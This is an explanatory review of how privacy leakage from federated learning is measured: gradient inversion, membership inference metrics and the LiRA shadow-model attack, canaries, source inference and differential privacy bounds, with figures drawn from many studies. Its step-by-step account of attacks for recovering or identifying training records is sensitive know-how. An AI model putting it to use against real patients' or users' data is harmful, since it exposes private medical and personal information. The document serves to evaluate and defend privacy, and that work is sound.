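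Batch size and number of steps pull against each other, because larger batches mean fewer steps per pass through the data. Guo and colleagues gave an attacker full knowledge of how a client trained during one pass. Raising the batch size from 1 to 16 then increased leakage by all three of their scores, with SSIM going from 0.30 to 0.51. When the attacker ignored the training details and treated the update as a single step, the scores disagreed:

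| Batch size | PSNR | SSIM | LPIPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11.40 dB | 0.230 | 0.225 |
| 8 | 11.53 dB | 0.182 | 0.251 |
| 16 | 11.57 dB | 0.150 | 0.275 |

Leakage rises slightly with batch size when measured by PSNR but falls when measured by SSIM or LPIPS. The PSNR differences are too small to mean much, but reporting only PSNR would have left out the drop in leakage found with the other two metrics.

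The model's architecture can matter more than the batch size. Guo and colleagues found that ResNet-50 resisted attack better with one picture per batch than the smaller network ResNet-18 did with 64. *Practical Feasibility of Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning* (Valadi, Beerens and colleagues, 2025) compared two versions of ResNet-18 that differ mainly in whether a normalisation step comes before or after each main calculation. Only one version gave reconstructions with recognisable structure. SSIM scores hardly separated the two versions. An unrecognisable reconstruction scored 0.041 and a recognisable one scored 0.030, so the researchers had to judge success partly by eye.

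They also attacked five modern networks trained on full-size photographs. With one picture per batch, the attack produced a partly recognisable reconstruction only for Swin-T. Adding a second picture to the batch reduced that reconstruction to near noise.

Leakage also changes during training. Du and colleagues attacked nine networks over 100 rounds and found that reconstruction worked mainly in the early ones. Guo and colleagues explain that the gradients of different pictures become more alike as a model improves, which makes the pictures harder to tell apart. An evaluator who tests only the last round could miss most of the risk. But in one attack, where a malicious server alters the model's weights, the trained model leaked more than the untrained one.

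For the network VGG-11, PSNR fell below 10 dB after about 15 rounds, which Du and colleagues took as a sign that nothing private leaked. The attack probably did fail in those rounds, but a low PSNR alone does not establish this, because a perfect copy brightened by a third of the full range would also score below 10 dB.

### What a failed attack proves

The risk of reconstruction affects whether federations go ahead. Valadi and colleagues describe a Swedish pilot in which two healthcare providers trained a model to predict readmission after heart failure. The Swedish data protection authority concluded that the model weights might allow reconstruction of private information, and the project was not extended.

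All three feasibility studies consider the danger limited when the server is honest but curious. Du and colleagues call the attacks "constrained, fragile, and easily defensible", and Valadi and colleagues consider reconstruction improbable for modern, well-tuned image models. Malicious servers are far more dangerous. Guo and colleagues inserted a specially designed layer and recovered 60 or 61 pictures exactly, even from batches of 64. They still regard this attack as impractical because clients can detect the change, though only clients that check for it will.

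One counterargument is that a failed attack may just be a poor attack. Valadi and colleagues found an example when they attacked YOLOv8-nano, an object detector, in an unusual training mode. The attack returned a uniform picture at ordinary numerical precision, but recovered faint, visible structure at higher precision.

Newer attacks keep extending what can be reconstructed. *Enhanced Privacy Leakage from Noise-Perturbed Gradients via Gradient-Guided Conditional Diffusion Models* (2025) uses an image generator to rebuild pictures from noisy gradients, and concludes that adding noise alone does not guarantee privacy. *Gradient Inversion through Linear and Affine Subspace Constraints* (Bouros, 2026) uses the mixtures of inputs that simple layers reveal, which substantially improves reconstruction in some settings. Moderately overestimating the batch size generally does not make its reconstructions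 worse. *Uncovering Gradient Inversion Risks in Practical Language Model Training* (2025) argues that researchers have underestimated the threat of gradient inversion to language models, a threat that Du and colleagues consider limited.

Valadi and colleagues separate the two explanations by testing whether the gradient points towards the real picture. They move step by step from random noise to the original and check whether each step improves the match more than random steps of the same size. Where random steps usually did as well or better, full attacks also failed, which suggests that the search had no useful signal to follow. The test did not work for full-size photographs, and two networks passed it but still resisted reconstruction.

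The case that reconstruction risk is low is persuasive for large modern image models that train for many steps, since three research groups reached that conclusion with different tests. It does not extend to every hospital, and Valadi and colleagues warn that common medical set-ups, with small networks and low-resolution images, resemble the ones they found vulnerable. They also used only one target picture per setting and excluded attackers who have learned what such pictures generally look like. Even when an attacker cannot reconstruct a picture, membership inference may still be possible because it needs much less information.

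Bourne and Allison avoid the problem of weak attacks by calculating a minimum error for every possible attack. Their method applies to training with added noise. It assumes an attacker who sees every intermediate version of the model and knows all the other training records. For a record described by m numbers,

average squared error ≥ (m / 2πe) × 2^(2(h − γ)/m) − a correction

Here h measures how unpredictable such records are before training, and γ is how many bits of information training reveals about one record. The correction removes the effect of some noise that the proof introduces. The guaranteed error is lower when the data is more predictable or training leaks more. An evaluator can calculate the limit on γ before training starts, from the amount of noise and the share of records used in each step.

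On four image datasets, the method guaranteed some reconstruction error even under privacy budgets that researchers usually consider weak. Since the guarantee is an average over records, an unusual patient's scan could still be reconstructed with less error than the guaranteed average. A federation that trains without noise gets no such guarantee and can only estimate its risk by running known attacks.

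## Membership-inference success rates

In membership inference, the attacker already has a record and wants to know whether it was in the training data. The answer can be sensitive. If a federation trains a model on patients with a particular disease, anyone who learns that a person's record was included can infer that the person probably has the disease, as Zhao, Qian and colleagues note in *Membership Inference Attacks with False Discovery Rate Control* (2025).

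### A hypothesis test on each record

Researchers measure membership leakage with a game. In the version from *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (Carlini, Chien and colleagues, 2021), an evaluator trains a model on a random sample of records, then tosses a coin to decide whether to pick a record from the training data or a fresh one from the same source. The attacker receives the record with its correct label, queries the model, and guesses whether the record was in the training data.

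Membership inference is a hypothesis test. The attacker assumes that a record was not in the training data (the *null hypothesis*) and rejects that assumption only if the score they give the record as evidence of membership exceeds a threshold. A higher threshold causes fewer false positives but more false negatives, which are members that the attack misses.

The simplest score is based on the model's error on the record. Training reduces the error on the training records, so a small error suggests the record was one of them. If the model gives one patient's correct diagnosis a probability of 99% and another's 60%, the attacker rates the first patient as more likely to be in the training data.

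### Five measures of success

*Balanced accuracy* is the share of correct answers when half the candidates are members. Guessing scores 50%. It can be calculated from the two rates:

balanced accuracy = (true positive rate + 1 − false positive rate) / 2

*Advantage* is the true positive rate minus the false positive rate, which is 0 for guessing and 1 for a perfect attack. Balanced accuracy equals one half plus half the advantage, so the two measures always give the same ranking.

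The *area under the ROC curve* measures how well the attack ranks members above non-members, and does not depend on a threshold.

The *true positive rate at a low false positive rate* is the share of members the attacker finds with a threshold strict enough to flag only a tiny share of non-members, such as 0.1%.

*Precision* is the share of flagged records that really are members. Unlike the other four measures, it depends on how common members are among the candidates. If that share is p,

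precision = p × true positive rate / [p × true positive rate + (1 − p) × false positive rate]

Suppose a broad attack flags 60% of members and 40% of non-members, while a selective attack flags 5% of members and 0.1% of non-members.

| Measure | Broad attack | Selective attack |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 60% | 52.5% |
| Advantage | 20 percentage points | 4.9 percentage points |
| Precision if half the candidates are members | 60% | 98% |
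| Precision if 1% of the candidates are members | 1.5% | 34% |

The broad attack has higher balanced accuracy and advantage, and the selective attack has higher precision. But when members are rare, even the selective attack flags more non-members than members. If half of 100,000 candidates are members, it flags 2,500 members and 50 non-members. If only 1,000 are members, it flags 50 members and 99 non-members. To reach 90% precision in the second case, its true positive rate would have to be 891 times its false positive rate.

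Most experiments use equal numbers of members and non-members. If someone tested every resident of a city against a hospital's model, a much smaller share would be members, so the precision measured in such an experiment would greatly overstate the precision this person could achieve. Carlini and colleagues prefer true and false positive rates to precision because the real share of members is often unknown.

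Precision is useful because it shows how far an attacker can trust a positive result. *Generalization and Membership Inference Attack a Practical Perspective* (2026) recommends reporting it at a fixed true positive rate, since a high-precision attack compromises some people's privacy even if it finds few members. Zhao and colleagues use the *false discovery rate*, the expected share of flagged records that are not members. Their method, which can be added to existing attacks, compares each candidate's score with those of known non-members and flags candidates so that the false discovery rate stays below a level chosen in advance.

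### LiRA and the low-false-positive standard

Until 2021, most papers judged attacks by balanced accuracy or the area under the curve. Carlini and colleagues objected that both are averages, whereas a privacy breach harms particular people. In their example, an attack that identifies 0.1% of users with certainty and guesses about the rest has the same balanced accuracy, 50.05%, as one that does barely better than guessing for every user.

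A membership-inference attack that uses only the model's error had a balanced accuracy of 60% against a network trained on 25,000 CIFAR-10 photographs. Among the 1% of photographs with the smallest error, which the attack should rank as most likely to be members, only 48% were members. Among the 1% with the largest error, all were non-members. The attack could reliably identify non-members, but at a false positive rate of 0.1% it found no members.

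Carlini and colleagues therefore recommended the true positive rate at a very low false positive rate, such as 0.1% or 0.001%, and many later papers adopted it. They also introduced the *likelihood-ratio attack*, or LiRA, which does well by this measure. It has four steps:

1. The attacker trains many *shadow models*, which imitate the target model, on random samples of similar data. Each candidate record is in the training data of half of them.
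2. For each candidate, the attacker collects the probability p that each shadow model gives to the correct label, and converts it to log(p / (1 − p)). On this scale the values roughly follow a bell curve.
3. The attacker fits one bell curve to the shadow models trained with the record and another to those trained without it.
4. The attacker queries the target model and calculates how much more likely its answer is under the "with" curve than under the "without" curve. This ratio is the record's score.

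LiRA uses a likelihood ratio because, by the Neyman-Pearson lemma, no other test could find more members at the same false positive rate if the attacker knew exactly how likely the target model was with and without the record in its training data. LiRA approximates this ideal test using only the model's confidence in the correct label.

The curves matter because some records are easier to classify than others. Suppose the target model gives an ordinary scan's correct label a probability of 99.85%, which is 6.5 on the converted scale. Shadow models average 6.2 when trained with that scan and 6.0 without it. For an unusual scan, the target model gives the correct label a probability of 97%, or about 3.5, and shadow models average 4 with the scan and 1 without it. If every curve has a standard deviation of 1, the ratio is about 1.1 for the ordinary scan and about 20 for the unusual one. An attacker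 who looked only at the model's error would flag the ordinary scan first, although the model would have classified it almost as well without training on it.

Carlini and colleagues compared LiRA with earlier attacks on CIFAR-10:

| Attack | Balanced accuracy | True positive rate at a 0.1% false positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Model's error only | 59.4% | 0.0% |
| Outliers only | 53.5% | 2.2% |
| LiRA | 63.8% | 8.4% |

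The outlier attack makes confident guesses only about the 10% of records least like the others. Its balanced accuracy is therefore low, but it finds members that the error-only attack misses. LiRA beats both attacks on both measures.

The choice of measure can also reverse the ranking of the models under attack. LiRA was more successful against a network trained on ImageNet, a large photograph collection, than against the CIFAR-10 networks when measured by the area under the curve, but less successful at low false positive rates. This may be partly because Carlini and colleagues used 256 shadow models in the attacks on CIFAR-10 networks but only 64 for ImageNet.

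LiRA takes a lot of computation, and it works best when the attacker can closely imitate the target's training. *ImpMIA* measured how much this matters on CINIC-10, another set of small photographs. At a false positive rate of 0.01%, LiRA found 7.6% of members when the attacker knew the training settings, had candidates from the same source as the training data, and knew what share of them were members. It found 2.3% without these advantages. The paper's own attack needs no shadow models. It looks for the candidates whose gradients best add up to the model's weights, so the candidate pool must contain at least part of the training data. This attack found 3.7% of members with the same advantages and 5.3% without them.

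Which attack is stronger depends on what the attacker knows. In a federation, the server and the other clients have the shared model's weights and usually know the training settings, but they may not have enough similar data to train shadow models.

### The dispute over the area under the curve

The objection to the area under the curve is that it includes thresholds no attacker would use. Carlini and colleagues point out that false positive rates above 50% account for more than half of a typical area. The two attacks from *ImpMIA* compared earlier were not an isolated pair. Five attacks on the same CIFAR-10 models had almost the same area:

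| Attack | Area under the curve | True positive rate at a 0.01% false positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| ImpMIA | 0.81 | 2.76% |
| LiRA | 0.80 | 0.55% |
| RMIA | 0.80 | 0.19% |
| Size of the gradient | 0.81 | 0.11% |
| AdaSIF | 0.80 | 0.05% |

ImpMIA and AdaSIF differ little in area under the ROC curve, but at a false positive rate of 0.01%, ImpMIA finds 55 times as many members. On CIFAR-100, the two metrics rank RMIA and ImpMIA in opposite orders. RMIA has the larger area, 0.97 against 0.95, but finds only 6.7% of members, compared with 14.9% for ImpMIA.

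Kravchik Taub, Grabovski and colleagues (2026), in *LeakBoost*, report a larger reversal. Their attack generates an image that activates the target network in the same way as the candidate, then passes it to an existing attack, GLiR. Against the older image network AlexNet, trained on CIFAR-100, adding this step to GLiR reduced the area under the ROC curve from 0.675 to 0.653 but raised the share of members found at a 1% false positive rate from 1.6% to 30.5%. An evaluator who compared only the areas would have chosen plain GLiR and missed most of the leakage.

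Some researchers still prefer the area under the ROC curve. Zare and Shamsinejadbabaki (2026), in *Res-MIA*, call it well suited to membership inference because the threshold may vary from one deployment to another. They attacked a model trained by ten simulated clients with 5,000 CIFAR-10 images each. Their attack reduces an image's resolution step by step and measures how quickly the model loses confidence, since confidence falls faster for training images. Its area was 0.88, compared with 0.75 for an attack based on the model's error.

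The only reported point on the ROC curve is a false positive rate of 19% at a true positive rate of 80%. With equal numbers of members and non-members, this gives a precision of about 81%. If 1% of the candidates were members, precision would be about 4%. The attack clearly detects membership on average, but these figures do not show whether it can identify anyone with confidence. When the threshold varies between deployments, there is good reason to report more than one point on the curve, because the area under it does not give the error rates at each threshold.

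A better reason to report the area under the ROC curve is that it needs less data. It uses every test record, while the true positive rate at a low false positive rate depends on the few non-members with the highest scores. Kravchik Taub and colleagues tested 10,000 non-members, so a false positive rate of 0.1% is ten false positives. They consider lower rates unstable because one more false positive could change the result a lot. Zare and Shamsinejadbabaki used 1,000 non-members, so the same rate is one false positive. *Membership Inference Attacks on Recommender System* (2025) therefore recommends reporting the area together with the true positive rates at 0.1% and 1%, if the test set is large enough.

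Kaissis and colleagues reject the area too, but they also object to its usual replacement because nobody has agreed on what counts as a "low" false positive rate. Researchers can therefore try several and report the one that makes their attack look best. Published choices vary widely. Carlini and colleagues go as low as 0.001%, while *Single-Sample Black-Box Membership Inference Attack against Vision-Language Models via Cross-modal Semantic Alignment* (2026) uses 5% and calls it "stringent". A company that wants its system to look safe could instead report a rate at which the attack fails.

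One compromise is the *partial area*, the area under only the part of the curve below a chosen false positive rate. For AlexNet on CIFAR-100, the partial area up to 1% was 0.0017 for LeakBoost and 0.000085 for GLiR, where guessing would give 0.00005. This measure ranks LeakBoost far ahead, as the true positive rates do, and depends less on a single threshold. Researchers must still choose a cutoff, though. Kravchik Taub and colleagues use 1%, and *Membership Inference Attacks for Unseen Classes* uses 5%.

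Kaissis and colleagues' objection is right about any single number, including the partial area. It is weaker against the original proposal, because Carlini and colleagues also asked researchers to always publish the full ROC curve, on logarithmic scales that make the low rates visible. Of the two single numbers, the true positive rate at a low false positive rate is more informative for someone who fears being identified, provided the evaluator fixes the false positive rate before running the attack. However, it is an average over members, so it does not show which of them are most at risk.

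### The NIST genomics exercise

The soybean exercise shows how much these choices matter when the test set is small. NIST (2025) invited the public to attack models trained on genetic data, to test how well differential privacy protects clients from an untrusted server. Each soybean record had 125,767 gene variants, but each of the four clients held only about 50 to 200 records. With so many variants and so few plants, a model can easily memorise its training data. Each client also trained for 100 passes, which makes memorisation more likely.

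The contestants acted as a malicious server that could query each client's model. They also had other soybean records and the full membership list of client 4, to simulate a client colluding with the server. The blind test asked them to match 73 records to clients, and NIST scored the share of correct answers. Teams could submit three entries before each update of the rankings, and only the best one counted.

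Bertoli won the parts of this test that used either no privacy noise or the loose privacy budget. His combined attack used a classifier to weigh the seven simpler attacks and the model's error. He trained the classifier on client 4's records, whose membership he knew, then adjusted it for the other clients using records he knew were not in their data.

Bertoli reports accuracies of 53.4% without noise, 38.4% at epsilon 200 and 24.7% at epsilon 10, against about 26% for random answers. These figures cannot be compared with balanced accuracies from other studies because the test had five possible answers: any of the four clients, or none. An accuracy of 53.4% would be close to guessing in a test with two possible answers. Bertoli describes his result as consistent with the 53% to 60% that attacks typically reach elsewhere, but those figures come from two-way tests.

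People misread the other entries in the same way. *Developing Metrics for Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning* (Mitchell, 2025) reported that most teams re-identified 20% to 30% of the records, even for models with differential privacy. Random guessing would achieve about the same rate, so this result is not evidence of a serious leak.

Bertoli also measured true positive rates, but only for client 4, because he did not know the full membership of the others. The table repeats the earlier comparison of the combined attack with the simplified LiRA and adds a second limit on false positives. The attacker had too little data to train shadow models, so the simplified LiRA estimated only how large the model's error should be on non-members.

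| Members of client 4 found | Simplified LiRA | Combined attack |
|---|---|---|
| No noise, false positive rate at most 1% | 92% | 46% |
| No noise, at most 3% | 100% | 100% |
| Epsilon 200, at most 1% | 0% | 31% |
| Epsilon 200, at most 3% | 8% | 38% |
| Epsilon 10, at most 1% or 3% | 0% | 0% |

Whether epsilon 200 protects client 4 depends on the attack. Bertoli suggests that noise hides the difference in error between members and non-members, but that the seven simpler attacks together still reveal some information about membership because their mistakes partly differ.

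Success rates also depend on the limit on false positives. Without noise, the simplified LiRA finds more members than the other attack at a 1% limit, but both find every member at 3%. With 103 non-members, the 3% limit allows two more false positives than the 1% limit.

The comparison also favours the combined attack, because Bertoli trained its final classifier on some of client 4's members and tested it on the rest, whereas the simplified LiRA used no known members. A server attacking an honest client would not have a list of known members. Noise may not explain the whole drop from the first version to the second, because the models without noise used a different optimiser and a different type of normalisation layer from the models with noise.

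Both of Bertoli's tests concern the clients' own models, which a server can query if it receives each client's update separately. They do not measure how much an outsider could learn from the averaged model.

According to NIST's *Genomic Data PETs Testbed & Dioptra Webinar* (2026), the most successful membership attacks worked about equally well against the models without noise, at epsilon 200 and at epsilon 10. The best attack on the most vulnerable client's model had a success rate of 80%. One contestant built a highly successful attack with the help of GPT-4o, so attackers may not need much expertise.

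This is hard to reconcile with Bertoli's results. At epsilon 10, his attack fell to chance and no other entry he lists scored above 27.4%. The results may differ because the organisers looked at individual clients, while the blind test combined all of them. The combined score could hide a client whose model leaked at every noise level. The 80% also cannot be compared with Bertoli's true positive rates, because NIST gives no false positive rate for it.

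In both accounts, the strict privacy budget greatly reduced accuracy. Bertoli simulated federated training with shorter local training than in the exercise, and tested the models on plants not used in training. Accuracy was about 93% without noise, 80% to 85% at epsilon 200, and 16% to 47% at epsilon 10, compared with about 25% for guessing among the four possible seed colours. While preparing the exercise, the organisers found that membership attacks could still succeed at noise levels well above those that made a model useless for its task, so poor accuracy does not show that a model protects its training data.

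## Leakage from the most exposed records and clients

An attack's success rate over a whole dataset shows how many members the attacker finds, but not how likely the attacker is to find a particular member. If an attack finds 4% of members, each member may face a 4% risk, or the attacker may find the same 4% every time and never the others.

### Name and shame

*Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading* (Aerni, Zhang and Tramèr, 2024) illustrates the problem with an absurd defence called "name and shame", which outputs 1 if one particular person's record is in the training data and 0 if it isn't. It is useless as a model, but it reveals nothing about anyone else.

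The attacker knows the truth about one record and has to guess about the rest, which gives equal true and false positive rates. If D is the set of candidate records and |D| is their number, then

true positive rate ≤ false positive rate + 1/|D|

At a false positive rate of 0.1%, the attacker finds at most 0.2% of members among 1,000 candidates, and at most 0.102% among 50,000. The defence looks safer as the dataset grows, even though it always fully exposes the same person. A federation could likewise improve its score by adding hospitals whose patients are hard to identify, without protecting the patients it already exposes.

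A milder version of this occurs in real data. Aerni and colleagues used 20,000 models, each trained on a random half of CIFAR-10, to calculate a true positive rate for every photograph. They ran LiRA, the likelihood-ratio attack, and set each photograph's threshold so that the attack wrongly flagged it as a member for at most 0.1% of the models trained without it. The attack identified the most exposed photograph for 99.9% of the models trained on it. Over the whole dataset, it found about 4% of members at the same false positive rate.

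The most exposed photographs were mislabelled, ambiguous or unusual, such as people labelled "truck", a bird on a car, or a boat on land. *Membership Inference Attacks Beyond Overfitting* (2025) likewise found that vulnerable images mostly lie at the edge of their category, such as a cat behind a red net. In hospital data, the equivalent might be the record of a patient with a rare condition or a wrong diagnosis.

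### Canaries

Measuring a false positive rate of 0.1% for a single record requires training thousands of models. Aerni and colleagues reduce this number by using *canaries*, which are inserted records meant to be about as exposed as the most exposed real ones. They train 64 models and insert 500 canaries, each into the training data of half the models. This gives 32,000 guesses, 16,000 of them about non-members, so a false positive rate of 0.1% corresponds to 16 false alarms.

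Photographs with random wrong labels make better canaries than the 500 most exposed real photographs. The real photographs together give a true positive rate of 63%, because exposure drops quickly after the first few. The mislabelled ones come much closer to the 99.9% of the single most exposed photograph. A model can learn a random label only by memorising it, and learning one doesn't help it learn the next. If the canaries were 500 photographs of boats on land, the model would learn that boats can be on land, and each photograph would be less exposed.

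### Five defences tested again

Aerni and colleagues then tested five defences that offer no formal guarantee:

- HAMP randomises the confidence that the model reports.
- RelaxLoss keeps the error on training records from falling too low.
- SELENA trains the final model on predictions from models that had not seen the record in question.
- DFKD trains the final model on synthetic images.
- SSL learns to recognise image features without labels. They tested two versions, SimCLR and MoCo.

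They compared these with DP-SGD, the standard method for differentially private training, which limits each record's influence and adds noise. The table gives true positive rates at a 0.1% false positive rate.

| Defence | LiRA on ordinary photographs | Adapted attack on canaries | Model accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| DFKD | 1.3% | 72.2% | 91.8% |
| SSL (MoCo) | 2.0% | 65.0% | 88.4% |
| HAMP | 2.1% | 28.5% | 88.0% |
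| RelaxLoss | 2.2% | 74.1% | 88.6% |
| SSL (SimCLR) | 5.8% | 40.6% | 88.1% |
| SELENA | 6.8% | 52.7% | 92.9% |
| DP-SGD, more noise | 0.7% | 2.7% | 88.3% |
| DP-SGD, less noise | 2.2% | 9.5% | 91.1% |
| No defence | 13.4% | 100% | 94.1% |

Measured leakage from the five defences rose by a factor of 7 to 56, and their privacy ranking changed. DFKD, which had looked safest, fell to second to last, and SELENA rose from last to the middle.

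The attacks and canaries had to suit each defence. Against HAMP, the attacker ignored the reported confidence and checked whether the model correctly labelled 18 shifted or mirrored copies of a photograph. SELENA was vulnerable to near-duplicates, because a model trained without one picture may have been trained on its near-duplicate with a wrong label, and can pass that label on to the final model. The attack's true positive rate on mislabelled canaries was 13.8%, rising to 52.7% when the dataset also contained copies of them.

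DP-SGD did better than all five at similar accuracy. HAMP, the best of the five, leaked about ten times as much as the noisier DP-SGD version. The noise was too weak for a meaningful formal guarantee, with epsilon in the thousands or higher, but it still protected the canaries. This advantage disappeared at higher accuracy. When the researchers tuned DP-SGD to reach 91.8% accuracy, it leaked 63.2%, more than SELENA did at 92.9% accuracy.

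The experiments cover only one dataset, and the second column of results differs from the first in both the attack and the records. The SSL attack also needs the model's weights, which a federation's server and clients have but an outsider may not.

### Later evidence on the most exposed records

Later studies have confirmed the main argument in other settings. *Does Training with Synthetic Data Truly Protect Privacy?* (2025) found that privacy evaluations that leave out the most vulnerable records can severely understate the risk from methods that replace a dataset with a small selection or a synthetic summary. *Rectifying Privacy and Efficacy Measurements in Machine Unlearning* (2025) used an attack tailored to each record to test methods for removing a record's influence from a trained model. At a 1% false positive rate, the attack's true positive rate on vulnerable records was about 12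 times that of average-case attacks on CIFAR-10 and about 9 times on CIFAR-100.

In *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff* (2026), changing how reconstruction attacks search for a face raised the leakage measured under leading defences by a factor of 1.16 to 6.59, which supports the case for adapting attacks. Researchers have also adopted the canary procedure, and *Calibrating One-Round Membership Inference with Neighbors* (2026) uses the same numbers of canaries and models.

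Canary tests can be unreliable because a defence can detect the canaries. *Revisiting the Provable-Auditable Privacy Gap of DP-SGD* (2026) studies a defence that filters out canary-like records during training, and examines whether it removes minority groups' records more often. With such a defence, a low score on canaries could mean that the model never learned from unusual people's records.

The most exposed real records are also hard to identify. In *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions*, Jebreel, Sánchez and colleagues (2026) trained models with standard precautions against overfitting, which made LiRA much less effective. At very low false positive rates, the attack flagged different records from one training run to the next. Ranking records by their likelihood ratio was more stable, but the top of the ranking still changed. *Exploring the limits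 of strong membership inference attacks on large language models* (2025) reports that predictions of whether a record was in the training data can also flip when the order of that data changes. A hospital therefore can't treat the records flagged in one audit as a list of its patients at risk.

*On Reliability of Membership Inference Vulnerability Evaluation* (2026) agrees that averages can hide the most vulnerable records, but says that finding them by their true positive rate at a low false positive rate is computationally infeasible. It suggests calculating each record's area under the ROC curve instead. This measure is probably more stable, but may miss a record that leaks completely in a small share of training runs.

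### Different attacks find different people

Attacks with similar overall scores can also identify different records as exposed. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) compared seven attacks in *Membership Inference Attacks as Privacy Tools*. On CIFAR-10, LiRA and an attack that adjusts for each record's difficulty both found 0.5% of members at a 0.1% false positive rate, with areas under the ROC curve of 0.59 and 0.60. These figures alone could mislead an evaluator into treating the two attacks as interchangeable.

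Wang and colleagues used the *Jaccard index* to compare the members that different attacks found. The index is the number of members found by both attacks divided by the number found by at least one, so it is 1 for identical sets and 0 for sets with no overlap. They ran each attack six times with different random seeds, at a false positive rate of 10%. The index was below 0.4 for most pairs of attacks when they counted every member an attack found at least once, and below 0.1 when they counted only members found in all six runs. Even two runs of the same attack had an average index below 0.4, except for one attack that involves no randomness.

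Some of this disagreement is noise. Two attacks that each flagged a random 20% of members would have an index of about 0.11, so a low index alone doesn't prove that attacks specialise in different people. Combining attacks gives better evidence. The best single attack found 1.0% of members at a 0.1% false positive rate. Requiring six runs of one attack to agree raised the best result to 2.2%, and pooling four attacks treated this way raised it to 5.0%.

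One failed attack therefore doesn't show that a person is safe. A defence may also score well because it protects the people the chosen attack tends to find, while others remain exposed. Running several attacks several times takes more computation, but some attacks can use the same shadow models. LiRA and a related attack shared 20 shadow models and together found about twice as many members as either did alone.

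### Which client held the record

Hu, Salcic and colleagues introduced *source inference* in *Source Inference Attacks in Federated Learning* (2021). In this attack, an honest-but-curious server has a record that it knows was in the training data and tries to work out which client held it. The answer could link a patient to a psychiatric clinic or an anonymous user to a particular phone.

The server tests each client's model on the record and picks the client whose model has the smallest error. If the errors are 0.2 for one hospital's model and 0.9 and 1.1 for the others, the record probably came from the first. *Source Inference Attacks* (2023) shows that this method does better than guessing when a client's model behaves differently on its own training data than the other clients' models do. If all the models give the same error, the errors don't identify the source. The attack needs separate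 updates, so secure aggregation, which shows the server only their sum, would block this version.

Heterogeneity makes some clients easier to identify than others. *FinP* (Zhao, Srewa and Elmalaki, 2026), short for "fairness-in-privacy", proposes a way to measure and reduce this inequality. It estimates how strongly each client's model overfits compared with the others. It then gives the clients that appear most vulnerable less weight in the average and a stronger penalty for overfitting in their local training.

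### Measuring uneven risk

For each client, the researchers calculate the share of its records that the server attributes correctly. Their two main measures of how this share varies across clients are the largest gap between any two clients and the *coefficient of variation*, which is the standard deviation divided by the mean.

A measure of spread can improve because everyone becomes more exposed. Suppose the server correctly attributes 10% of the records from each of two hospitals and 40% of those from a third. The largest gap is 30 percentage points and the coefficient of variation is 0.71. If another system raises all three rates to 60%, both measures fall to zero, although every hospital is worse off. Zhao and colleagues call this privacy version of levelling down a "failure mode", so they also report the average success rate.

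Results on handwriting from ten people, each acting as one client, show why both kinds of measure are needed. Random guessing would succeed 10% of the time.

| System | Average success | Coefficient of variation | Largest gap, in percentage points | Model accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 39.3% | 0.305 | 40 | 65.0% |
| FinP, weakest setting | 37.0% | 0.305 | 37 | 64.2% |
| FinP, strongest setting | 30.7% | 0.408 | 41 | 60.1% |
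| DP-SGD, epsilon 151 | 29.7% | 0.272 | 26 | 50.0% |
| DP-SGD, epsilon 31 | 12.7% | 0.555 | 24 | 5.7% |

FinP's strongest setting reduces average exposure but makes the risk less even across clients, as measured by both the coefficient of variation and the largest gap between clients. DP-SGD at epsilon 31 is the most unequal system by the coefficient of variation but the most equal by the largest gap. The coefficient is the standard deviation divided by the average, so it can rise when the average falls, even if the clients' rates move closer together.

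Zhao and colleagues conclude that DP-SGD makes unequal exposure worse. Their data from 30 people's phone sensors supports this, though the largest gap rises only slightly, from 48 points to 49 or 50. On the handwriting data, whether exposure becomes more unequal depends on the measure. At epsilon 31 the model is also nearly useless, so its low leakage isn't a reason to deploy it.

The most exposed client's rate would be a useful addition, but the study's reported maximum doesn't fit its definition as the highest rate for any client. For the phone data without a defence, the maximum is 22.4% while the largest gap between two rates is 48 points, and such a gap cannot exceed the higher rate.

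For the handwriting data, Zhao and colleagues also combine level and spread into one number, using a welfare function from the economist Amartya Sen. This is equivalent to a weighted average of the share of each client's records that the server fails to attribute, with more weight on more exposed clients. For three clients, the weights are 5/9, 3/9 and 1/9. In the hospital example, the first system scores 0.73 and the second scores 0.40, which correctly ranks the second lower because it exposes every client more. Unlike the two measures of spread, this score never falls when every client becomes safer.

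### How many people are affected

Worst-case measures also have a limitation, which is that they don't show how many people are exposed. If one system fully exposes 5 of 50,000 patients and another exposes 5,000, the most exposed patient has the same risk in both. An average shows the thousandfold difference, which matters to a hospital estimating how many people a breach would harm. Aerni and colleagues accept that it is legitimate to ask either what proportion of records an attacker can identify or whether the attacker can identify any, and they ask evaluators to say which question they care about.

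An average over clients can differ from an average over people because it weights every client equally, regardless of size. Suppose the three hospitals with rates of 10%, 10% and 40% hold 6,000, 3,000 and 1,000 records. The mean of the three rates is 20%, but the server would correctly attribute about 1,300 of the 10,000 records, or 13%.

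## Privacy budgets and what they do not say

A differential privacy guarantee, unlike a measured attack success rate, covers every possible attack, including those not yet invented, and every record, however unusual. Two systems with the same privacy budget can still protect people very differently, because the budget does not specify what the guarantee protects, whom people have to trust, or how well attacks can do at other points on the ROC curve.

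### The limit on membership inference

Call two datasets *neighbours* if one is the other with a single record added. A randomised training procedure M satisfies (epsilon, delta)-differential privacy if, for all neighbours D and D′, in either order, and every set S of possible results,

Pr[M(D) is in S] ≤ e^epsilon × Pr[M(D′) is in S] + delta

Adding or removing one record can multiply the probability of any result by at most e^epsilon, where e is about 2.718, apart from a small extra probability delta.

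The limit on membership inference follows directly. Suppose D contains a patient's record and D′ is the same dataset without it. Let S be the set of trained models for which an attacker would answer "member". The probability on the left is then the attack's true positive rate and the one on the right is its false positive rate, so

true positive rate ≤ e^epsilon × false positive rate + delta

Swapping the two datasets and looking at the answer "non-member" gives a second limit:

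1 − false positive rate ≤ e^epsilon × (1 − true positive rate) + delta

Kulynych, Gomez and colleagues (2024), in *Attack-Aware Noise Calibration for Differential Privacy*, state both limits in a single formula. They also give the highest possible advantage (the true positive rate minus the false positive rate), which is (e^epsilon − 1 + 2 delta) / (e^epsilon + 1). With a delta of 0.00001, the limits are as follows:

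| Epsilon | Highest true positive rate at a 0.1% false positive rate | Highest advantage, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.11% | 5 |
| 1 | 0.27% | 46 |
| 2 | 0.74% | 76 |
| 4 | 5.5% | 96 |
| 8 | 99.97% | 99.9 |

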